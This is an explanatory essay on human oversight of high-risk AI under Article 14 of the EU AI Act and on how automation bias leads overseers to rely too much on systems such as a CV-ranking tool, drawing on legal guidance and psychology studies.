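# Human oversight of high-risk AI: avoiding overreliance and the power to override

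## What the law requires of high-risk AI and its overseers

Human oversight of AI means that people can watch an AI system while it runs, judge its output and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires this for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Overseers must be able to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, and to disregard its output or stop the system.

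Suppose an employer advertises one post and receives 200 applications. A software tool scores the CVs and shows a recruiter the top five. It ranks one applicant 60th because it handles the wording of her experience badly, and it places another in the top five mainly because his CV repeats the advertisement. If the recruiter invites those five, she accepts an output that she should have rejected, which is overreliance. Rejecting a good ranking because she distrusts software would be underreliance, but Article 14 names only overreliance. To avoid it, the recruiter has to suspect that the ranking may be wrong and have some way to act on that suspicion.

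### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6, available on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. One is based on Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws covering products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. Under this route, an AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires a third-party conformity assessment (a check, in principle by an outside body, that the product meets the rules) before sale.

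An amending regulation narrowed this route in July 2026. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. AI that only assists the user, tunes performance or adds convenience does not qualify. Products in Section B of Annex I, such as road vehicles, mostly stay under their own sector's laws, which are to adopt matching requirements later. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that this group now includes machinery.

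The applicant-ranking tool takes the other route, through Annex III. This annex covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

To be high-risk under Annex III, a system must have one of the particular uses the annex names within each of these areas. The list is exhaustive unless the European Commission amends it. Point 4(a) covers the recruitment and selection of people. The Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. It also uses hiring to explain why the rules exist: when nobody can find out why a system reached its result, it is hard to tell whether it treated someone unfairly.

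Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding a use has no effect if the rest of the presentation promotes that use. For example, a provider cannot market a tool for every purpose and then exclude hiring in the terms of service.

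Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider who claims the exemption must document the reasoning and register the system.

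Under the draft guidelines, a ranking tool does not meet that last condition by preparing a shortlist for a recruiter to choose from. The European Commission's *Employment* page, which gives examples from the guidelines, classes a job-matching and ranking tool as high-risk even though the recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement algorithmic recommendations", because the scores are a primary input to the choice. A background-check tool that sorts applicants by risk is also high-risk, even though a caseworker formally reviews the files, because it profiles applicants and in practice its output heavily influences who advances. Software that schedules interviews, or checks a bar membership number against an official register, qualifies for exemption.

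In its draft guidelines, the European Commission makes this a general rule. It reasons that human involvement cannot change the purpose a provider intends for a system, and so has no effect on whether the system falls under Annex III. The type and degree of involvement can be evidence that one of the exemptions applies, for instance that the task is narrow or preparatory. But a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring a person to take part.

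This rule seems right. If having a recruiter review the ranking took the tool out of the high-risk class, adding her oversight would remove the duty to make it effective. The rule also assumes, like the rest of Article 14, that a person who is free to disagree with a ranking may still follow it.

### Provider, deployer and designated overseer

The Act assigns duties by role. According to the National Law Review's summary of the definitions in Article 3, a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority in a professional context. In the hiring case, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

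An employer can become a provider without realizing it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of a firm that builds an agent to screen CVs, or uses a general-purpose chatbot for the same task. That firm must itself meet the design duties of Article 14.

The designated overseer is the natural person to whom the deployer assigns oversight of the system: here, the recruiter. The word "natural" does some work. A second AI model that checks the first one's rankings may be a sensible safeguard, but it cannot be the overseer that Article 14 requires. (Choosing a competent person and giving her training, authority and support is the deployer's job under Article 26.)

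### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. Its first paragraph, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to develop a high-risk system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that natural persons can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The Article does not define "effectively", but the word must at least exclude oversight that exists only on an organisation chart. If the ranking tool shows five names and doesn't let the recruiter open the other 195 files, she cannot oversee it effectively, however diligent she is.

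Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This includes risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The inclusion of misuse may matter for overreliance. If the tool's instructions tell recruiters to read the files before deciding, and a busy recruiter never does, she is arguably misusing the tool in a predictable way. The oversight measures would then have to address the resulting risk, and the provider could not excuse itself by pointing to the instructions.

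Under paragraph 3 the measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A tool that sends rejection letters on its own needs stronger measures than one that only orders a list for someone to read. The provider may use either or both of two types of measure. It can build a measure into the system where that is technically feasible, such as a control that lets the recruiter move a candidate up the list and record why. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having the recruiter read a random sample of low-ranked files before she sees any scores. The provider must work out both types before the system goes on the market. A provider could still build in very little and hand the employer a page of advice, limited only by the requirements that the measures be "commensurate" and that people be able to oversee the system "effectively".

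Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, in five points:

- (a) properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it so as to detect and address anomalies
- (b) remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- (c) correctly interpret the output
- (d) decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or otherwise disregard, override or reverse its output
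- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

All five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate". This qualifier is separate from "commensurate" in paragraph 3, which sets the strength of the measures by three named factors. It concerns how far each ability has to go for a given system, and it names no factors. A stop procedure for the ranking tool can be simple, since halting a ranking harms nobody so long as no rejection letters go out. A surgical robot halfway through an incision needs a much more careful one. A provider could perhaps use the phrase to drop a point entirely for some systems. That would be hard to do with point (b) in recruitment, because the text applies that point "in particular" to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, and a tool that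 ranks applicants is one of these.

(A fifth paragraph adds a check by two people before anyone acts on a match from remote biometric identification, with exceptions.)

### Awareness of overreliance is not its absence

Points (b), (d) and (e) set different requirements, and a provider can meet one while failing another, although the three are easily lumped together as "keeping the human in control".

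Point (b) concerns the overseer's awareness of her own possible tendency to rely too much on the system, while point (d) concerns what she can do to an output. In the hiring case, she disregards the ranking when she closes it and decides from the files alone. She overrides it when she puts number 60 on the shortlist in place of one of the five before the invitations go out. She reverses it when she withdraws a rejection that has already gone out. Point (e) concerns the system's operation. For example, she halts the tool because it has begun to score every applicant at zero. The recruiter needs both awareness and the power to act, because she won't use an override if she never doubts the ranking, and without one she can only complain when she does.

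Point (b) requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that the overseer *can remain aware* of a *possible tendency*. It does not require anyone to show that the tendency is gone or small, or that it has stopped producing bad decisions. For example, the ranking tool might display a banner warning that scores may be wrong and asking the recruiter to review all candidates. If the recruiter reads the banner, agrees with it, and still invites the top five every week for a year, the provider has probably met its duty under the wording of point (b) alone.

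Point (b) can arguably be read more strictly. Paragraph 4 implements the paragraphs before it, so point (b) must serve oversight that is effective and aims to prevent or minimise risk. If a provider knows that its interface leads recruiters to approve nearly everything, adding a warning does not obviously make the oversight effective. An authority could find a breach of paragraph 1 without considering point (b).

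Article 14(2) requires only that oversight "aim" to prevent or minimise risks, and Article 14 has no measure of overreliance and no threshold for it. Legislators named the phenomenon and could have told providers to prevent or limit it, but they asked only for awareness. There was a reasonable case for stopping there, since a software company cannot guarantee what another organisation's employee thinks.

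The text does not expressly require the absence of overreliance. Whether it does so implicitly is an open question that only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle authoritatively. Similarly, points (d) and (e) require only that the overseer be able to override or stop the system, so a year without a single override is not in itself a breach, since the ranking might have been good.

### Where the wording came from

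In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group listed human agency and oversight first among seven requirements and described three forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene during the design cycle and monitors the system in operation. With a human in command, a person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects on society, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

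The Commission's proposal for the Act, of April 2021, replaced these labels with a list of what overseers must be able to do. It already contained most of today's paragraph 4, including the point on automation bias in nearly its present form. The Act of June 2024 softened the requirement to "fully" understand the system to one of "properly" understanding its relevant capacities and limitations. It also added that a stopped system must halt in a safe state. Point (d) keeps the older idea of command by including the power to decide not to use the system in a particular situation.

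### When the duties begin

No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the amended text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council of the EU cited delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. The European Commission's consolidated version of 27 July 2026, the day the amendments took effect, marks no change to the wording of Article 14.

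According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the Act applies to systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, which was the starting date before the postponement. A private employer could therefore keep using an old, unchanged ranking tool without Article 14 ever applying to it.

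Those guidelines are still a draft, and the final version will not be binding. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, according to a Commission notice. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless calls them a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach and expects national authorities to follow them. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission means to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. As of autumn 2026, it does not appear to have done so.

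These guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk. The European Commission has promised separate guidelines on the requirements, but those do not appear to have come out either. Until they do, providers have no Commission guidance on how much oversight is "effective", or on how to enable a recruiter to "remain aware" of automation bias in practice.

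## Who oversees, and who must equip them

The AI Act requires the software company that sells the ranking tool and the employer that uses it to put the recruiter in a position to oversee the tool. The Act places no duty on the recruiter herself. The software company controls whether the tool has an override button, while the employer controls how much time the recruiter has for oversight.

### From the provider's risk analysis to the employer's instructions

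Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. Suppose testing shows the tool ranks people too low when they describe their experience in unusual words. Under Article 9(5), the software company should first try to fix this in the design. If part of the problem remains, it should add controls and give the employer information and, where appropriate, training.

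The company must also consider how much knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer, and the context in which the deployer will presumably use the system, so it shouldn't design for an ideal recruiter with unlimited time. But Article 9(3) limits the company's duty to risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce. If recruiters at one employer overrely on the tool only because they are short of time, the company can argue that it isn't responsible for managing that risk.

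The company then builds its oversight measures into the tool or specifies them for the employer, under Article 14(3). Article 13 requires the company to describe these measures in the instructions for use, along with the tool's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. A useful instruction gives the employer something to schedule or check, which "apply human judgment" does not. For example, it might warn that the tool handles unusual wording badly and require a recruiter to read ten randomly chosen low-ranked files before seeing any scores.

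Article 26(1) requires deployers, here the employer, to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to these instructions. Article 26(3) leaves them free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. The employer may therefore decide who reads the ten files and when, but someone must read them.

Article 26(5) requires the employer to monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, to pass information back to the provider. If the employer has reason to think that the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when recruiters follow the instructions, the employer must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

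Suppose the recruiter notices over several weeks that the tool ranks applicants returning from parental leave near the bottom. She can correct each shortlist, but her employer has the duty to suspend the tool. She needs to know whom to tell, and that person needs the power to switch it off. Article 26 sets out no procedure for reporting her concern to that person, so the employer has to create one.

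The July 2026 amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26 unchanged. For some regulated products, however, they allow the European Commission to limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Article 26 is not among these articles, so a hospital would still have to assign competent people to oversee a diagnostic device even if the Commission had limited the manufacturer's duties under Article 14.

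### Competence, training, authority and support

Under Article 26(2), the deployer must choose overseers who have the competence, training, authority and support needed for the task. The Act doesn't define these four words. The interpretations below are plausible ones for a recruiter with 200 applications and a ranked list.

To be competent, she must be able to judge an application without the tool, because otherwise she has nothing to compare its ranking with. She must also know roughly what the score measures and where it tends to go wrong. A recruiter with twenty years' experience may have only the first kind of knowledge, and a data analyst only the second.

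Training gives her that knowledge and keeps it current. An experienced recruiter probably benefits most from seeing the tool fail on real files, such as the applicant it placed 60th because of her wording. Training also has to be updated when the tool changes. If the software company changes the model in March, what she learned in January about its weak spots may no longer hold.

Authority means she can decide without asking. She has it if she can put number 60 on the shortlist herself. If she can only propose the change to a manager who has not read the file, the manager holds the power to override, and the employer has arguably assigned oversight to the wrong person. An employer may reasonably want a second opinion on unusual choices, but requiring one only for departures from the ranking is a problem because she can then decide alone only when she agrees with the tool.

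Support includes time. A recruiter who spends three minutes on each of 200 applications needs ten hours. If she gets half an hour, she has nine seconds per application, which is enough to look at a score and a name. She can oversee the tool without reading every application closely, but she needs enough time to find some of its mistakes. Support plausibly also includes access to the full applications and to someone who can answer technical questions.

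The consequences she faces for rejecting many rankings are harder to place under any of the four words. Her manager might count each rejection as a delay, or she might have to write a justification when she rejects a ranking but not when she accepts one. She would then have formal authority but a good reason not to use it. Article 26 contains no rule against penalising an overseer for disagreeing with the system. Her employer can ask why she rejects so many rankings, since she may be wrong. But unless it also questions a colleague who never rejects any, it is checking only for underreliance.

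### The AI literacy duty after July 2026

Article 4 sets a separate AI literacy duty for providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission first proposed to shift this duty entirely from companies to itself and the member states.

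Parliament and Council kept a duty on companies but weakened it. The new Article 4, as reproduced by the European Union, requires companies to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" of their staff, but does not oblige them to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the recitals, a stringent duty did not suit every type of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

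The recruiter's own level of knowledge still matters legally if the recruiter is the designated overseer. The disclaimer covers only the obligation in Article 4, and Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) points out that deployers of high-risk systems remain subject to the more specific requirements of Article 26(2). Recital 91 of the AI Act describes the competence of overseers as including an *adequate* level of AI literacy.

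However, Article 26 will not apply to the ranking tool until 2 December 2027. Until then, the AI Act's only duty to train the recruiter is the weaker one in Article 4, which her employer can probably meet with a general AI course that doesn't cover the tool.

### The law names the bias in one place and its causes lie in another

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this division of duties does not fit the problem. The Act mentions automation bias only in Article 14(4)(b), which requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. But the bias occurs at the deployer, where a person uses the system's output. The psychological research they draw on links it to many conditions there, including workload, training, tiredness and accountability for decisions.

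A provider controls the system's design, interface and instructions. The employer decides how many files the recruiter must handle, what training she gets and how it judges her work. Laux and Ruschemeier trace the mismatch to the Act's origin in European product-safety law, which places responsibility first on the manufacturer. That approach suits a lift, whose safety depends mainly on how it was built, better than it suits the ranking tool, because a recruiter at one employer can review the tool's output carefully while a recruiter at another routinely approves it.

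The provider's instructions can partly close this gap. Since deployers must follow them, the software company could require a minimum reading time, and the employer would have to provide it. But the company has little reason to do so, because employers buy a ranking tool largely to save recruiters' time, and a rival whose instructions demand less of it will look cheaper. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat point (b) as a simple duty to notify, and doing so is also the cheapest way to comply.

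They also describe the opposite risk, that a cautious provider might design its tool to make overseers doubt it, for instance by displaying a warning at every step that it is unreliable. The recruiter would then reject good rankings, which would harm the employer and the applicants whom the tool had rightly placed high. The provider would bear little of that harm, because Article 14 mentions only overreliance.

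### Can Article 26 close the gap?

Laux and Ruschemeier propose to close the gap by interpretation. Article 26(2) requires the "necessary" competence, training and support but does not say what they are necessary for, so they would read it together with Article 14. They argue that if legislators thought automation bias important enough to name in the binding text on oversight, deployers must also enable their overseers to be aware of it, to the extent that deployers control its causes. They claim only that this reading is possible and plausible.

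There are good reasons for this reading. The meaning of "necessary" depends on the task, and the Act lists in Article 14(4) what overseers must be able to do. It would be odd if the software company had to make the tool suitable for an overseer who knows about automation bias, while the employer could assign someone who had never heard of it.

On the other side, legislators named the bias in one article and left it out of the other, perhaps deliberately. Article 26(3) protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The Act also provides for fines against deployers who breach Article 26, so an employer can fairly expect the text to state its duties before an authority penalises it. The argument from Article 26(3) seems the weakest, because that paragraph concerns how a deployer carries out the provider's measures and does not allow the deployer to make oversight impossible.

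How well the reading works depends on what the employer has done wrong. It works well if the employer trains recruiters to operate the tool but never mentions that people tend to follow such rankings too readily. Training for overseers that omits the one bias the Act names is hard to describe as the necessary training.

Suppose the employer explains the bias thoroughly but allows only half an hour for 200 files. A duty to enable *awareness* does not help, because the recruiter is already aware. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that better workload distribution can make the bias less likely without making anyone more conscious of it. They argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so if awareness proves insufficient, providers and deployers must adopt proportionate measures that actually counteract the bias. But the word "effectively" appears in a paragraph about how the system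 is designed, so applying it to the employer's staffing requires a second inference. The duty to give necessary "support" covers workload more directly. Nobody can oversee a ranking of 200 people in half an hour, with or without the bias, so the employer has failed to give that support whatever Article 14(4)(b) means.

In a third case the employer allows enough time but pays a bonus for speed and questions every departure from the ranking. The four requirements in Article 26(2) do not mention incentives. A court could hold that a recruiter lacks real authority if using it would lose her the bonus, but that stretches the meaning of "authority", and the employer would have a respectable defence.

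So the reading seems sound for training, unnecessary for the worst cases of workload and doubtful for incentives. The doubt about incentives matters because an employer can change them cheaply and without touching the software, and no court has settled the point.

### Draft standards and the Spanish guide

Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest a remedy that needs no change to the Act. Harmonised standards could refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with findings on automation bias and other relevant biases.

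A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared on 7 August 2026 and is open to public comment until 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page of the German standards body DIN. The draft comes from a joint committee of the European standardisation organisations CEN and CENELEC. A provider that follows the standard will gain a presumption of compliance only once the organisations finish it and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

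DIN sells the text and makes only the table of contents freely available. The headings in DIN's table list three categories of oversight measure:

- retrospective review
- alert-triggered intervention
- continuous monitoring

Going by the ordinary meaning of these terms, a recruiter might review last month's shortlists, respond when the tool flags an unusual pattern, or watch the rankings as they arrive. The headings do not show how the draft defines the categories or when it calls for each.

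Other headings cover integrating oversight with risk management, the measures that deployers implement, "overload and conflict", training material, automation bias, and the functions for intervening in a system. The drafters have at least taken up subjects that are partly under the deployer's control, though the headings alone don't show what the clauses require of anyone.

Even a finished standard may do little for employers. The presumption of compliance in Article 40(1) of the Act covers the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15, while the deployer's duties are in Article 26, in a different part of the Act. The 2026 amendments have the Commission request standards that also cover that part, to help companies comply with the AI Act and product-safety law together. But that part also contains providers' duties, such as quality management, so the request need not produce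 any standards for deployers.

AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, offers more practical advice in its guide to human oversight, which sets out what the provider and the deployer should each do for each oversight measure (AESIA, 2025). The guide grew out of Spain's pilot sandbox, a programme in which companies tried out the Act's requirements under supervision. It is not binding, and the agency planned to update it once the Digital Omnibus had passed.

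Under the guide, the provider supplies the oversight interface and guidance on governance, and the deployer adapts that governance to its own organisation. Everyone who works with the system receives training and is then assessed on it. The deployer decides how much autonomy the system gets, and the provider builds the mechanisms for it. For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect. In one of its invented examples, a system proposes amounts of financial aid for families, and a public official reviews each application before setting the amount.

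For automation bias, the guide recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The provider builds this mode to work only in test environments, where a false output cannot harm anyone. The deployer runs it before launch and in training, and analyses how people respond. For the ranking tool, the software company might plant a few unsuitable applicants in the top five of a practice round, and the employer would see which recruiters notice.

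This is close to the shared responsibility that Laux and Ruschemeier want, and it is more specific than anything in the Act's text. However, a recruiter who knows she is in a practice round may check more carefully than she would on a busy working day. AESIA's guide also puts too much responsibility on her when it describes final responsibility for a prediction or decision as inherent to the people who interact with the system, since the Act places its duties on the organisations that build and use it.

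An international standard that gives guidance on human oversight of AI systems, ISO/IEC 42105, is also being drafted. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists it as a draft that was open to comment until 16 February 2026. It is separate from the European standard, and following it would not give an employer a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

### Authority to change a decision in other laws

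The AI Act requires the overseer of a high-risk system to have authority. Data protection law uses the same idea to settle the earlier question of whether a machine or a person took the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent.

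Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture, for a decision to no longer count as solely automated. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A recruiter would fail this test if they were not allowed to alter the shortlist, or if they were allowed to but looked only at the scores.

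Giving the person responsible real authority may not stop a decision from counting as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, on a German agency that supplied credit scores to lenders, the Court of Justice looked at the whole process of granting a loan. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, the test is whether the automated score was decisive for the final decision, even if the person responsible had formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. They conclude that complying with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act does not rule out an automated decision under Article 22. An employer could buy a compliant tool, train its recruiter and give her full authority, but if she then invites the tool's top five candidates every week, applicants could still argue that the tool decided. They would struggle to prove it, since an outsider can hardly establish who really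 made a decision.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law with provisions that depend on whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act does not explicitly require the person to have authority to change the result, although involvement without it would be hard to call meaningful. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts. The Act also permits most significant automated decisions, provided that people can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

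California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making, adopted in 2025, are more explicit. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If an employer meets all three conditions, its tool falls outside the rules on automated decisions. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, by contrast, a ranking tool remains high-risk even if a qualified person reviews its output. Californian employers therefore have a stronger incentive to give recruiters real authority, but also to claim falsely that they have done so.

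South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European model. Businesses that offer high-impact AI, which includes systems for hiring decisions, must provide for people to manage and supervise it. The Act itself does not specify what the supervising person must be able to decide or change.

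## How overreliance arises

A recruiter with training, time and full authority over the shortlist can still follow a bad ranking. Psychologists studied this tendency in aviation long before software ranked job applicants. Most of the recent experiments concern doctors, partly because researchers can often check a medical decision against a correct answer.

### Errors of commission and omission

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, uses a definition of automation bias by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people treat automated cues as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" and so make two kinds of error. They follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or miss a problem because the system did not flag it (errors of omission).

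A single ranking can lead the recruiter into both kinds of error. She makes an error of commission if she invites the man in the top five whose CV mainly repeats the advertisement, and an error of omission if she never opens the file of the woman whom the tool wrongly ranked 60th. The employer may well discover the first mistake at the man's interview, but may never discover the second, because nobody meets the woman.

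*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both errors in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had only the instruments. Participants with the aid were more likely to miss events it failed to report than participants without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, many followed it even though the instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. The unaided group makes this experiment especially useful, because without it one could argue that people missed the events simply because they were hard to see.

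### Complacency in monitoring

Automation bias affects how people use advice when making decisions, while complacency affects how they monitor an automated process. Complacent people check the process less often than they should because it has always worked. The recruiter shows automation bias if she looks at a ranking and accepts its order without judging the applicants herself. She is complacent if she stops looking at the rankings and doesn't notice that the tool has scored every applicant since Tuesday at zero.

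In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. They concluded that the two overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appeared mainly when people had other tasks to do while monitoring the automation. Experts and novices alike showed both tendencies, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented them.

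Complacency is hard to establish in a single case. If a tool fails once a year, checking it every hour would be wasteful, and someone who checks it weekly may miss the failure through bad luck. We can't call that person complacent without some idea of how often a sensible person would have checked.

### Attention moves to other work

People who check a system that is usually right seldom find errors, so they turn their attention to their other work. This may be reasonable on any given day, for example when a recruiter has interviews to arrange and the system's ranking of candidates looks fine.

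*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking study in which researchers gave readers AI prompts that wrongly indicated no cancer. Median sensitivity, the share of cancers that a reader finds, fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also fixed their gaze less often and for less time when they reviewed these cases. At least some of the cancers were therefore probably missed because readers looked less, although a short look could also mean that a reader had already decided.

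### An early suggestion anchors judgement

Advice can also affect how people interpret the evidence they examine. Psychologists call this anchoring, where a judgement stays close to a value or answer the person saw first. If the recruiter sees a score of 92 before she opens a CV, she may assume a two-year gap was parental leave, but if the score is 41, she may see the same gap as a bad sign.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested how false alarms from commercial software affect radiologists looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. The software made at least one false finding on half of the scans. Among inexperienced readers, the share of ratings that called a scan unremarkable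 fell from 63.3% to 23.3% when they had the false findings. The share did not change among very experienced readers.

Because the same people read the same scans under both conditions, differences between readers or scans cannot explain the drop. But the study had only nine readers and 20 scans, and no hospital would keep software that raised a false alarm on half of its patients. The result also fits two explanations. An inexperienced reader may have mistaken a harmless curve in an artery for a bulge because the software had marked it, which is anchoring, or she may have seen nothing unusual and deferred to the software anyway.

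Anchoring may matter more when advice comes earlier. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised test of a voice-based tool that offers suggestions while the physician is still gathering information and forming hypotheses. At that stage, she has no diagnosis of her own to compare with the suggestion. The suggestion may also influence which questions she asks next, and therefore what evidence she sees.

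### Errors become too rare to expect

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for target objects in artificial images resembling baggage scans. When targets were rare, searchers missed a larger share of them because, after many images without a target, they gave up each search sooner.

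An overseer looks for errors in a system's output, and these become rarer as the system improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on limiting how much AI-assisted material reviewers receive, gives a formula for the number of errors they miss. If there are V outputs, each has a probability p of containing an error, and the reviewer detects an error with probability d, then the expected number of undetected errors is V × p × (1 − d).

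Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and gets 10% of them wrong. A reviewer catches 80 of the 100 errors, so 20 get through. A new version gets only 2% wrong, but the reviewer has stopped looking after weeks without finding anything, so 20 errors still get through. If the new version's error rate were below 2%, fewer errors would get through than before, even with no reviewer. The formula does not imply that the detection rate, d, falls when the error rate, p, does. Naito relies on earlier research for that claim.

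Experiments on AI advice can hardly reproduce this effect, because a session lasts only an hour or two and must contain enough errors to measure. Studies of cancer screening have the same problem. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examines how high prevalence and AI support affect radiologists. Half of its mammograms came from women with cancer, a far higher share than in real screening. People who see an error every few minutes have good reason to stay suspicious, so laboratory studies probably underestimate overreliance where its main cause is the rarity of errors.

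### Time is short and the system seems authoritative

Naito also measures time pressure by dividing the reviewer time available by the time needed to review everything properly. For the recruiter who has half an hour for ten hours' worth of files, the ratio is 5%. She can read ten of the 200 files properly or glance at all of them.

Evidence from patent offices suggests that a shortage of time makes reviewers more lenient rather than stricter. According to research that Naito cites, when a promotion leaves a patent examiner with fewer hours per application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are on average less valid. No AI was involved, but the recruiter's position is similar. She can accept the ranking with one click, but to reject it she has to find a better candidate herself.

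Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that automation bias is most dangerous when time is short, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. He thinks specialists who examine bone marrow samples face all three conditions. He presents no data, but each condition is plausible on its own. A system can seem authoritative because it has official approval, a good record or just a confident presentation.

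The way a system explains its output can have a similar effect. The RSNA, a North American radiology society, reports an experiment in which physicians received AI diagnoses with one of two kinds of explanation. Local explanations highlighted the part of the image the diagnosis was based on, and global explanations showed similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. They were quicker to trust advice that came with local explanations, whether or not it was correct.

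Local explanations were associated with a larger gain on correct advice than loss on wrong advice, so these figures don't suggest that they are harmful overall. But highlighting a region apparently made the advice more persuasive to physicians without helping them tell good advice from bad.

People may trust a language model's output because of its style alone. They tend to judge text true when it is easy to read, as Naito notes, and language models write fluently whether or not they are right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

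### Skill fades with disuse

Bainbridge (1983) described the problem for industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to monitor a system that usually works, and to step in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. People are poor at that kind of monitoring. The operator also gets less practice at the task, so she may be less able to do it than before when she has to take over.

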